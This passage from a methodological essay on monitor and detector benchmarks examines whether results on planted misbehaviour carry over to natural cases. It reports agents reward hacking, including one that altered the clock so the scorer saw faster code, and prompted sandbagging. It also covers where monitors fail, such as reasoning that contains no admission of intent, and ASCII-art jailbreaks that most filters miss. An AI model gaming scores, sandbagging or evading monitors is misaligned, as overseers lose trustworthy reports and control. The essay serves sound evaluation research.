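The archive can't measure false alarms. Every series contains an anomaly, and detectors can be built to assume this, so the archive doesn't test whether they can tell when to raise an alarm. Wu and Keogh accept this limitation and say that testers should measure false alarms separately.

### TSB-AD

Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, agreed with much of this criticism but thought the archive had introduced its own bias. Real series usually contain several anomalies, so labelling only the most prominent one can miss others. They also argued that trivial problems aren't always worth removing, because some sophisticated detectors fail even on those.

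The TSB-AD benchmark has 1,070 time series from 40 datasets, including data from Yahoo and the UCR archive. Four people inspected the series and removed those with obvious flaws. They also ran several detectors to help judge the labels. If at least one detector found the labelled anomalies, they took this as evidence that the labels were good. If none did, the anomaly might be hard to detect, the label might be wrong, or the series might not contain enough context to identify the anomaly.

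Using detectors to check labels is sensible, but it can favour anomalies that existing detectors can find. The risk is clearest where Liu and Paparrizos split multichannel recordings into single series. They scored each channel by its best result from any detector and kept only channels in the top 40% on each of several measures, so an anomaly that none of the detectors could find was unlikely to be kept.

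TSB-AD also corrected a problem with scoring. Many studies used point adjustment, which treats a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any point in it. Suppose anomalies last 300 points and make up 5% of a series, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. It has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of hitting any given anomaly at least once. Its F1 is about 0.89 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it. When Liu and Paparrizos used point adjustment to compare random scores with 32 real detectors, the random scores ranked 26th. They recommend VUS-PR instead, a version of average precision that allows for small errors in timing.

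On this benchmark, simple statistical methods did best on single-channel series, while neural networks were more competitive on multichannel series. The result supports Wu and Keogh's suspicion that the older datasets had exaggerated the advantages of complex methods.

Researchers were still using TSB-AD in 2026. In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) used it to show that a small neural network could outperform much larger ones, and they did not use point adjustment. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) used 350 of TSB-AD's 870 single-channel series, a selection that keeps large datasets from dominating the average, and also reported results on the original UCR archive.

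Anomalies are still dense in TSB-AD. *PaAno+* (2026) reports a density of 4.5% in the 350 single-channel series and 5.0% in the 180 multichannel test series. A detector's precision may therefore be much higher on TSB-AD than in real use, where anomalies are usually rarer.

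## Whether results on planted signals carry over

A benchmark can pass all these checks, with correct labels and no traces of planting, and still be a poor guide to signals that nobody planted, because the tester decided what the sabotage looks like. A model that sabotages a project without being told to may do it differently.

### Level and ranking

Results on planted signals can carry over to natural ones in two ways. The level of performance carries over if, for example, a monitor that catches 75% of planted signals at a false alarm rate of 1% also catches about 75% of natural ones. The ranking carries over if a monitor that beats another on planted signals also beats it on natural ones. A company deciding how far to trust its monitor needs to know whether the level carries over, while a company choosing between two monitors only needs to know whether the ranking does.

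Monitors can keep the same ranking on natural signals even if their detection rates fall. Suppose two monitors have a d′ of 3 and 2 on planted signals, so they catch 75% and 37% at a false alarm rate of 1%. If natural signals are subtler and halve both d′ values, the monitors catch only 20% and 9%, but their order is the same. The ranking does not carry over if natural signals are weaker and the detection curves cross, as with monitors A and B in the first example, or if one monitor leads only because it detects traces left by the planting.

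To test the level, a tester needs natural signals collected without regard to how easy they are to find, because cases that people happened to notice will include too many obvious ones. To test the ranking, the tester runs several detectors on the same planted and natural items. A somewhat uneven sample is acceptable for this test, provided the search for natural cases didn't favour one detector. Both tests need a fixed false alarm rate.

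An early example of a suitable design comes from airport security, where many airports project pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice them. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan*, proposed to test the realism of these pictures for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Screeners would examine real threat items, projected threats and ready-made images of bags with a threat inside, and the testers would count hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each. With all four counts, a tester can tell whether screeners find projected threats easier to see or just report threats more often.

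### Arguments for and against planting

The reasons for planting signals are mostly practical. The tester knows which items contain the signal, can vary its strength to plot a detection curve, and can make enough test cases for the statistical analysis.

The main objection is that planted cases may be more blatant than natural ones. They may also be more uniform, especially if they all come from one prompt. The tester also has to guess the proportions of easy and hard cases and of different kinds of attack.

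Training a model to misbehave, instead of instructing it to, keeps the instruction out of the transcript, but the tester still chooses what the model learns. Planted signals can also be harder to detect than natural ones, as the deliberately subtle objectives in *Spilling the Beans* may have been. In software testing, Andrews (2005) found that hand-inserted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. So a user can't correct for planting just by assuming that the true detection rate is lower than reported.

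### Natural and prompted misbehaviour

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains both kinds of signal. METR, which evaluates AI models, built the dataset to check the monitors that look for cheating in its own tests. The 10,919 transcripts show agents working on software and research tasks.

| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural, with a labelled behaviour | 171 |
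| Prompted to misbehave | 1,505 |
| Benign, reviewed by hand | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 |

The natural runs include 103 cases of reward hacking, where the agent bypassed or ignored its task's constraints, and 32 cases where it gave up with plenty of resources left. To find reward hacking, METR looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and had a model classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every case.

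The same staff also looked for natural sandbagging but found no examples of most kinds, including the most severe, so they instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often mentioned its instructions, so they had a second model edit the reasoning. For example, the second model changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". They had the reasoning from the benign runs edited the same way.

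The best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking was natural and nearly all the sandbagging was prompted, so the gap could come from the behaviour or its origin. Testing whether natural signals are easier to detect than planted ones would require natural and prompted cases of the same behaviour. METR tried to prompt reward hacking, but the prompts didn't work very well.

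Planting may partly explain another result. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to detection of reward hacking but lowered detection of sandbagging. METR suspects that sandbagging often leaves no trace in the agent's actions. Another possible reason is that a model instructed to sabotage tends to write down its plan. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might not, and access to its reasoning would then help the monitor less.

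The researchers tested whether monitors depend on clear reasoning by having a model rewrite it in four ways, making it shorter, vaguer, multilingual or full of digressions. Performance hardly changed, but the rewriting kept the admission of intent. The example of vague reasoning in their prompt contains the words "definitely should sabotage real thing". The test therefore shows that monitors still work when the style is odd, but it doesn't show whether they work when the reasoning contains no such admission.

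The 87% detection rate for natural reward hacking is also uncertain. If it comes from the 103 labelled cases, the 95% interval is about 80% to 92%. More importantly, METR expects about 6% of the presumed benign runs to be mislabelled, which would be around 490 runs, nearly three times the number of natural cases it found. The missed cases are probably less conspicuous than those METR found by searching, so 87% is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for all natural cases.

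Monitors miss some natural cases even though they are obvious. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a program faster, but instead changed the clock so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised its valid optimisations. Because the case wasn't subtle, adding planted cases of increasing subtlety would not have revealed this weakness.

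### From one test set to another

Some evidence on the ranking comes from testing monitors on artificial transcripts and then in more realistic settings. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers made two sets of synthetic transcripts, STRIDE and Gloom. They ranked many prompts for a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each ranking based on performance on one set. They then tested the worst, median and best prompts from each ranking in the more realistic settings.

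The three prompts from STRIDE kept their order. Of the three from Gloom, the worst still came last, but the best did worse than the median one, although their error bars overlapped. Improvements that people or automatic optimisation made to a basic prompt also carried over. These results are encouraging, but telling the worst prompt from the best is an easy test of a ranking. A company usually has to choose among several good prompts, and the evidence for that choice is weaker. Even a realistic test set may consist of planted cases.

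The level is less stable, even between two benchmarks that both use planted attacks. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, the published prompt for detecting hijacked agents, with two different language models. Both had an AUC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo. At its own threshold, one model flagged 88% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the benign ones, so 32% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of runs were attacks. On another benchmark, the same model flagged 31% of the runs without a hijacking, and the share of correct alarms would fall to 5% at the same attack rate. A company that relied on the AgentDojo result but had runs like those in the second benchmark would get about eight times as many false alarms as it expected.

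Detectors trained on planted signals can also lose their ability to rank items. Several detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift had an AUC between about 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than chance. The word-counting detector, which scored nearly perfectly on AgentDrift, flagged no AgentDojo runs at the threshold carried over from training. AlignmentCheck did much better, probably because it was not trained on either benchmark, though its makers had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Similarly, in the AutoMonitor-Bench training experiments, a monitor trained on insecure code missed most specification gaming.

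If a result doesn't carry over from one set of planted attacks to another, it is unlikely to carry over to natural attacks. A result that does carry over between planted sets may still not hold for natural attacks, because the planted sets can share unrealistic features.

### Simulated attacks on a network

Computer security has already had this debate. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real network traffic was too private and real attack data too sensitive to share, so the laboratory simulated both the ordinary traffic of an air force base and the attacks.

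In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh argued that nobody had shown the simulation to be a fair test. His main concern was the benign traffic. The laboratory claimed that it resembled traffic at real bases, but published no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on it at the same rate. Real networks carry a lot of harmless traffic that can look like an attack, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it. The volume of traffic also seemed far too low. He estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, compared with 500 kilobits per second at a university building with about 100 workstations.

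The mix of attacks was arbitrary. The data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 34 attempts to get in from outside, 99 attacks meant to disable a service and 64 probes for weaknesses. In practice, probes were by far the most common, so an overall detection rate for this mix is weak evidence of performance in use. Most of the attacks in the test phase also targeted only a few machines. A developer could have cut false alarms by ignoring the other machines, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

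These were reasons to doubt the results, but not proof that they were wrong. Stronger evidence came in 2003. According to KDnuggets (2007), a data mining newsletter, Mahoney and Chan built a trivial detector that could exploit a quirk of the simulation. Every packet has a "time to live", a counter that limits how far it can travel. This counter was 126 or 253 in all the malicious packets and 127 or 254 in almost all the benign ones, so a detector could find the attacks by checking the counter alone.

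Other quirks were less obvious. For instance, the simulated traffic came from a small, fixed set of outside addresses, so any new address looked suspicious, but new addresses appear on real networks all the time. Mixing real traffic into the simulation removes many such clues. The table shows how many attacks five anomaly detectors found before and after the mixing, with a limit of 100 false alarms. The figures in brackets count only detections triggered by a genuine feature of the attack.

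| Detector | Simulated traffic only | Mixed with real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| SPADE | 6 (2) | 1 (1) |

Every detector lost more than half of its detections, but the five stayed in the same order. The genuine detections fell too, perhaps because real traffic is more varied and the detectors used up their 100 false alarms sooner. The attacks were the same planted ones in both columns, so the comparison shows only the effect of changing the benign traffic. Four of the five detectors also came from the same research group and may have shared weaknesses, so the order might have changed with a more varied set of detectors.

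### Seeded software faults

Researchers can compare planted and natural signals more directly in software testing, because developers keep records of the faults they fix. The detector is a test suite, a collection of small checks that should fail when the program is faulty. To evaluate a suite, researchers often create mutants, copies of the program with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a different arithmetic operator. They then count how many the suite detects.

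*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults in five Java programs. Using the developers' own tests, the researchers built 480 pairs of test suites. The suites in each pair were identical except that one had a new or improved test that exposed a real fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite with this test should also detect more mutants. In 258 of the pairs, the test didn't run any more of the program's code, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of running more code.

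For 73% of the real faults, tests that detected the fault also tended to detect particular mutants. For another 10%, establishing such a link would require new or stronger ways of making mutants. The remaining 17% had no connection to mutants, so a suite could detect every mutant and still miss them. Across suites, detection of real faults correlated more strongly with the share of mutants detected than with the share of code run.

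The real faults were a selected group too. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as fixes and kept 357, requiring each to have an existing test that failed because of the fault and passed after the fix. This excluded faults that nobody had noticed or written such a test for, so the 17% may understate the share of real faults with no counterpart among the mutants.

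Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), objected that the correlation comes from the size of the test suites. A suite with 1,000 tests will usually detect more mutants and more real faults than one with ten, so both counts would rise together even if detecting mutants were unrelated to the quality of the tests.

The same mistake is easy to make with monitors, where the equivalent of size is how readily a monitor raises an alarm. Ten monitors that differ only in their alarm thresholds will rank in the same order by how often they raise an alarm on planted signals, natural signals and even benign transcripts. Unless all the monitors are set to the same false alarm rate, a tester could mistake this for proof that results carry over.

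### Fictional threats in luggage

The largest body of data on planted signals in daily use comes from airports. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1,199,838 projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

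Screeners who detected more projected threats also did better in covert tests, with the odds of passing nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their detection rate for projected threats. For an easy test with a gun at one of the checkpoints, this means a rise in the chance of detection from about 82% to 87% in the fitted model. The difficulty of the test mattered much more. For the same screener and the same kind of item, the detection rate falls to about 61% at the second level of difficulty and 35% at the third. However, the airport's quality control team reviewed these difficulty ratings after the outcome was known, and may have rated some items as hard because a screener had missed them.

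The detection rate for projected threats didn't carry over to covert tests. Average detection of projected threats rose over the four years to about 90%, but screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who detects 90% of projected threats will detect 90% of real ones. One reason for the gap may be that some of the projected images look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists the typical faults, such as a bomb that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above a laptop lying flat.

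The study leaves two gaps in the argument. The items used in covert tests are more realistic than projected pictures, but the airport planted them too, so the study compares two kinds of planted signal. It also has no false alarm rates for individual screeners. A screener who stops more bags will find more threats of both kinds, which could explain some of the link, just as test suite size may for software faults.

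Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 between projected and covert results in one dataset and none in another. These figures are hard to interpret because chance in either measurement weakens the observed correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences instead of luck. On average, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.9 for projected threats and 0.2 for a handful of covert tests, even a perfect correlation would appear as only √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.42.

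At this airport, a screener had to see between 93 and 189 projected threats in half a year for their results to reach a reliability of 0.7, but screeners averaged only two or three covert tests each over the four years. Comparisons of monitors on a few natural cases are similarly unreliable. If the monitors' ranking on 15 natural cases looks unrelated to their ranking on 1,500 planted ones, the small number of natural cases may be the only reason.

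### Estimating the natural mix

A user can partly correct for an unrealistic mix by reweighting the rates for each grade, as in the example of monitors A and B. This requires estimating how common each grade is among natural signals, and the cases a monitor has found give a biased estimate. Suppose a monitor has found 40 blatant and 8 subtle natural cases, and it catches 95% of blatant planted cases and 40% of subtle ones. Dividing each count by the detection rate gives about 42 blatant and 20 subtle cases in total. Subtle cases then make up 32% of the estimated total, compared with 17% of the cases found.

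The correction assumes that natural cases are as easy to detect as planted ones in the same grade. Someone also has to assign each natural case to a grade, which is difficult if grades are based on something like lines of sabotage and the natural case is a misleading report. Reweighting cannot account for kinds of signal that are missing from the benchmark. It could correct the shortage of probes in the DARPA data, but no weighting of mutants would represent the 17% of software faults that had nothing in common with them.

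Reweighting is safer for properties that the tester can observe directly. In AgentDojo, the hijacked and benign runs had different mixes of agent models, which could have helped a detector that recognised the models. When Abbasi and colleagues reweighted the hijacked runs to match the benign mix, AlignmentCheck's AUC changed only from 0.93 to 0.94, so the imbalance did not explain its high score.

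### A small natural set

Even a few natural cases are a useful check. If a monitor catches 24 of 30, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 63% to 90%. This is too wide to estimate the rate precisely, but it is enough to reject a claim of 98% based on planted cases.

A small set can give more evidence about the ranking if both monitors read the same cases. Suppose two monitors with the same false alarm rate disagree on 12 of the 30 cases, and the first is right on 10 of those 12. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The 18 cases on which they agree don't affect this calculation.

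Real cases are hard to find. If 100 transcripts in a million contain misbehaviour, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Testers therefore have to search for cases, and they should not do so with the monitors they want to compare, or with similar ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a search through 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents from a public dataset. Real use also has the advantage that there is no test for a model to detect, so its behaviour can't improve because it detected one.

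Engineers should also not tune a monitor's prompt on the natural set, because the set would then no longer show how the monitor performs on new cases.

### Planting in live traffic

A tester can also hide planted cases among real ones while the detector is in use. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image.

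This method solves the problem that worried McHugh most, because it uses real benign items and the alarm threshold already in use. It also tests what happens after the alarm. GovAI recommends that AI companies report what share of their staged attacks reach a human reviewer, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. A company could measure all three by mixing staged transcripts in with real ones, as long as reviewers can't tell which are staged and someone removes the staged cases before anyone acts on them.

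Planting signals can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and projection makes threats appear more often. This is partly intentional, since it keeps screeners alert. But Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. Planting won't change the scores of a monitor that scores each transcript separately, but it may make the people who review its alarms more alert.

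The method still depends on planted cases being about as easy to detect as natural ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large threat library representative of what screeners need to find, and GovAI similarly says that staged attacks give informative estimates only if they resemble real ones. Suppose a company plants 100 staged attacks and 60 reach a reviewer who recognises them. In the same period, reviewers confirm 12 natural cases. If natural cases are equally easy to catch, there were about 12/0.6 = 20 of them, and the company missed about 8. If its system catches only 20% of natural cases, there were about 12/0.2 = 60, and it missed about 48. The company would see the same counts in both scenarios.

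## How graded benchmarks go stale and how they are renewed

Even if a benchmark's results carry over to natural signals today, they may not in a year, because detectors improve, developers get to know the test items, and AI companies replace the models that monitors watch. Scores can stay high or even rise as this happens, so the tester has to look for other signs that the benchmark is out of date.

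### Five kinds of ageing

| Cause | Symptom | Would weaker signals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best detectors score too close together to rank | Yes |
| Test items or their generator leak into training | Detectors do worse on fresh items of the same strength, or on items from another generator | No |
| Developers tune to the published set | Detectors do worse on fresh items, even if their training ended before the set came out | No |
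| The monitored models change | Detection rates hold up on old transcripts but fall on current ones | No |
| New kinds of failure appear | None in the scores, but incidents occur that resemble no item | No |

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of 400 published items but only 80% of 400 fresh items of the same strength. The 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 15 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The language model behind the monitor may have seen the published items in training, or the monitor's developers may have tuned its prompt to them. If the model finished training before the items were published, prompt tuning is more likely.

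Developers can tune to a test set without meaning to. Suppose they test 20 prompts on 100 items each, and every prompt would catch 80% of signals in the long run. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring prompt will seem to catch about 87%.

Grading can help reveal a leak, but it doesn't repair one. A detector that has memorised the published items may catch weak signals almost as often as strong ones. Its detection curve will then be flatter on those items than on fresh ones.

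The model that writes the items can cause a similar problem. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues had an uncensored Mistral model write 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. In the first run, a small Mistral model used as a detector caught about 97% of the harmful requests, far more than any other detector. After a model from outside the test paraphrased the 380 requests, the Mistral detector caught about 94%, while no other detector's score changed much. The three-point drop is about 33 more misses, or roughly 9% of the paraphrased requests. New items from the same Mistral generator would not have exposed this advantage, because they would have had the same style.

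Transcripts can become outdated even if no detector has been trained or tuned on them. A monitor may catch 90% of the sabotage in transcripts from 2024 but miss much of the sabotage by current agents, because current agents use more tools or reveal less in their reasoning. The tester can check for this by testing the monitor on transcripts from current models at the same grades. New kinds of failure are harder to notice because the benchmark contains no examples of them.

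### How far weaker signals can go

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* defines saturation as many models exceeding 90% accuracy. A fixed threshold doesn't suit monitors, because a monitor that misses 1% of sabotage is much better than one that misses 10%. A better test of saturation is whether the benchmark can still distinguish between such monitors.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a systematic study of saturation, found that large test sets tend to saturate less. But when detectors score close to the maximum, testers can use weaker signals to tell them apart just as well with far fewer items. Suppose two monitors have a d′ of 5 and 5.5. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they catch 99.6% and 99.9% of signals, and the tester needs about 1,900 items to tell them apart. If d′ is proportional to signal strength, halving the strength lowers the values to 2.5 and 2.75. The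 monitors then catch 57% and 66% of signals, and about 200 items are enough.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* notes that saturation can simply mean that models do the task reliably, so a saturated grade isn't necessarily a failure. If every serious monitor catches blatant sabotage, the tester can keep a small sample of blatant cases to check that new versions haven't become worse at catching them.

Weaker signals also have a limit, because at some point the item no longer contains enough evidence for any detector. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates this limit for properties that only a comparison of two runs can establish, such as whether one customer's data affects what another customer receives. A monitor that reads a single run can only judge whether its transcript is more typical of runs with a leak or without one. The total variation distance, TV, measures how much the two sets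 of transcripts differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The best possible average of the detection rate and the true negative rate is

1/2 + TV/2

At a TV of 0.4, the highest possible score is 70%. The formula lets the tester determine whether a monitor failed because it is poor or because the item is impossible. Xu's nine language-model monitors were far from the limit, averaging 60.9% at a TV of 1, where a 20-line program scored 100%. Adding weaker signals to such a benchmark would serve no purpose yet.

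How soon a benchmark needs weaker signals depends on how fast detectors improve. Many monitors are general language models with a suitable prompt, so progress on general benchmarks gives a rough idea of that speed. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions. A grade that no monitor can handle when it is added may therefore not stay hard for long.

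But monitoring may improve more slowly than this. Waibl and colleagues tested six pairs of related models on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 1.4 |
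| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 2.2 |

The d′ values are approximate because the rates are averages over several datasets. They suggest that the newer Sonnet separates harmful from benign prompts better than the older one, while GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-5.2 mainly in having a higher threshold for raising an alarm.

### BELLS, from plan to leaderboard

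The BELLS series shows how a benchmark for monitors can change over two years. It comes from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and its creators planned for ageing from the start. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, proposed three kinds of test:

- Established-failure tests would compare detectors on well-known problems, using existing datasets.
- Emerging-failure tests would be small sets on recent problems, drawn from research papers, online forums and security reports. Independent testers would keep some of them private.
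- Next-architecture tests would prepare for systems that had no detectors yet, such as autonomous agents. Each would include a simple application, examples of normal and abnormal behaviour, and a basic detector to show that the task is possible.

The researchers also wanted to add emerging-failure tests continually and move some of them into the established group over time.

In one next-architecture test, a language model played text adventure games from a collection called MACHIAVELLI, with instructions to behave either ethically or as unethically as possible. The test used 200 transcripts of these games, half of each kind, with the instructions removed. A basic detector reached an average precision of 0.97 after reading 80 steps, where guessing would give 0.5. Better detectors given that many steps had little room to improve on this score, even when the test was released. The tester could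 have made it harder by letting detectors read only the first 5, 10 or 20 steps.

The transcripts are also dated because the agent chose each action from the current scene alone and had no tools such as web search. The label was only a proxy, since it recorded what the agent was told to do and some games offered few harmless choices.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested detectors on single prompts rather than agents, at three levels of harm: benign, borderline and harmful. They collected 330 prompts per level and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, for example by encoding a request or putting it in a story. They describe the 2024 work as a foundation that lacked a robust test procedure and a complete dataset.

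Harm levels resemble grades, but people can reasonably disagree on whether a monitor should flag a borderline prompt, such as a request for a free copy of Photoshop. The researchers therefore reported how often each detector flagged borderline prompts but left them out of the overall score. Disguising a request didn't always make it harder to detect. LLM Guard, a specialised filter, caught about 80% of harmful jailbreaks but almost none of the harmful prompts without a jailbreak, apparently because it had learned to recognise the disguise.

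GPT-4, with a simple prompt asking whether a request was harmful, had the best overall score, 0.93 out of 1. The best specialised product, NeMo, scored 0.82. GPT-4 had helped label the prompts, which may have given it a slight advantage. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general ability matters more than specialised training, but warned that models are updated frequently, so their results apply only to the versions they tested.

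By 2026, the conclusion no longer held for ordinary harmful content. The version of BELLS-O that Waibl and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML tested 28 systems, and a later version tested 33. On harmful requests, the specialised filter Qwen3Guard had the highest detection rate, at 94.9%, and two general models were not significantly worse. On harmful responses, the top five systems caught between 94.3% and 96.1%, and no two of them differed significantly. This part of the benchmark is nearly saturated at the top, but it still separates weaker systems such as ShieldGemma-2B, which caught only 18%.

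The choice of items probably contributed. Every item in BELLS-O is clearly harmful or clearly benign, which avoids disputes about labels but removes the cases most likely to separate good detectors from one another. Items with weaker signals but certain labels would be better than either borderline or obvious ones. For example, a tester could bury an undoubtedly harmful request in a long, otherwise harmless document.

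The jailbreak tests are much further from saturation. In one technique, the attacker draws the request in ASCII art, forming letters from keyboard characters. The median detection rate for these prompts was 11.6%, and 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of them. Dorn and colleagues had listed ASCII-art jailbreaks as an emerging failure two years earlier.

| Part of the 2024 plan | What the series had by 2026 |
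|---|---|
| Established failures | Large tests of harmful requests, harmful responses, jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Emerging failures | Some newer jailbreak techniques, but no separate set that grows over time |
| Next architectures | The one MACHIAVELLI test, with no agents or multi-turn attacks in BELLS-O |
| Private tests | A private full set in 2025, and datasets available on request in 2026 |

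The project therefore carried out most of the first part, some of the second and very little of the third. Other groups have since built tests for agent monitors, including the misuse benchmark with harm windows. CeSIA has made BELLS-O easier to update than its predecessors. The software's documentation, *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, explains how to add detectors and datasets, and the results appear on a public leaderboard.

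The published conclusions have also changed. In the later version, Waibl and colleagues no longer report a tenfold cost advantage for specialised filters on ordinary harmful content, and say that cost depends more on how a user runs a system than on the system's type. They also report prompt injection separately from jailbreaks and find that two specialised detectors perform best on prompt injection. Citations of a benchmark therefore need to include its version as well as its name.

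### Ways to renew a benchmark

A generator can produce fresh items whenever the tester needs them. The tester first writes down how to plant the signal at each strength and how to make the matched controls. For each release, they collect new originals, follow the same procedure and check a sample of the labels. They then run a few familiar detectors to see whether the signal at each strength is about as hard to detect as before.

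Generating short texts takes fairly little computing time. Waibl and colleagues needed about 12 hours to generate their samples of harmful and benign content, and 5 hours to paraphrase the responses. Checking takes more work. Two researchers approved each of the 1,400 requests, which would take about 93 hours if each reader spent two minutes on a request. Some items may still be impossible to produce reliably. The researchers had to leave out 74 jailbreaks in less common languages because the translations failed the quality check even after five attempts.

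A generator can also repeat the same mistake throughout a benchmark. Xu asked two leading language models to judge an earlier version of the leak benchmark, and both called it sound. A simple statistical test then found a bias in one direction that invalidated three of the findings. Generators therefore need the same checks at every release, and a language model's approval is not enough.

Private test sets make leaks and tuning less likely. Mariaccia and colleagues published examples but kept the full set private, partly to stop developers from gaming the benchmark. Wu and Keogh found wrong labels in the public time-series data, but outsiders can't easily check a private set this way. When a detector runs on its vendor's servers, the tester has to send the vendor every prompt, so the set isn't fully private. Developers who can submit many versions can also learn about the hidden set from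 their scores. A tester can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and using a different part of the hidden set each time.

With dated releases, the tester records when each item or technique first appeared and tests a detector only on those that appeared after its release. The OECD's catalogue entry *BELLS* describes this approach for jailbreaks, using types published after a detector's release as a stand-in for unknown future failures. Dated releases are one of the few remedies that address new kinds of failure, but only after someone has discovered them. LiveBench, a general benchmark, adds new problems every month. A monthly batch is usually too small to compare detectors grade by grade, so the tester has to combine several months.

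Repeated testing costs money too. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of language models, describes the conflict between testing often and the rising cost of doing so. One pass of GPT-5.2 over BELLS-O's 1,400 requests cost $0.69, but agent transcripts can be much longer and therefore cost more to test. The MACHIAVELLI transcripts averaged 92,500 words each. Frequent tests of agent monitors may have to use a small rotating sample, with the full benchmark reserved for major releases.

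A retirement rule determines when a grade stops counting. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) automatically gives a benchmark less weight when it no longer separates the top scorers of recent months. This rule needs an adjustment for monitors, because detectors also get similar scores when a grade is too hard for all of them. The unadjusted rule might drop the ASCII-art jailbreaks while nearly every detector still fails on them. A tester should retire a grade only if the best detectors all score near the maximum, and should add a weaker grade at the same time.

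### Linking two versions

New items make it harder to compare scores over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that successive general benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam do not share a difficulty scale. If a monitor scores lower on a new version, the items may be harder or the monitor may be worse. Comparing its scores on items that appear in both versions can show which explanation is right.

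Suppose the first version has 400 items with the signal, and a monitor catches 80% of them. The second version keeps 100 of these items, 80% of which the monitor had caught, and adds 300 new ones. A year later, the monitor's current release catches 65% of the items in the second version at the same false alarm rate. The table shows three ways to arrive at that score.

| Common items | New items | Overall | Likely explanation |
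|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 65% | The monitor is as good as before, and the new items are harder |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | The monitor is worse, and the new items are about as hard as the old ones |
| 89% | 57% | 65% | The monitor is better, and the new items are much harder |

The common items also show whether chance could explain a change in score. Suppose the monitor used to catch 80 of 100 common items. If it now misses 20 of those 80 and catches 5 it used to miss, its score falls to 65%. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only 0.4% of the time. If it instead gains 14 items and loses 5, its score rises to 89%, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Reliably detecting an improvement of this size takes more than 100 common items.

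The item response formula gives a rough estimate of how the old monitor would have done on the new items. When the current monitor catches 89% of common items and 57% of new ones, the difference in difficulty is

ln(0.89/0.11) − ln(0.57/0.43) = 2.09 − 0.28 = 1.81

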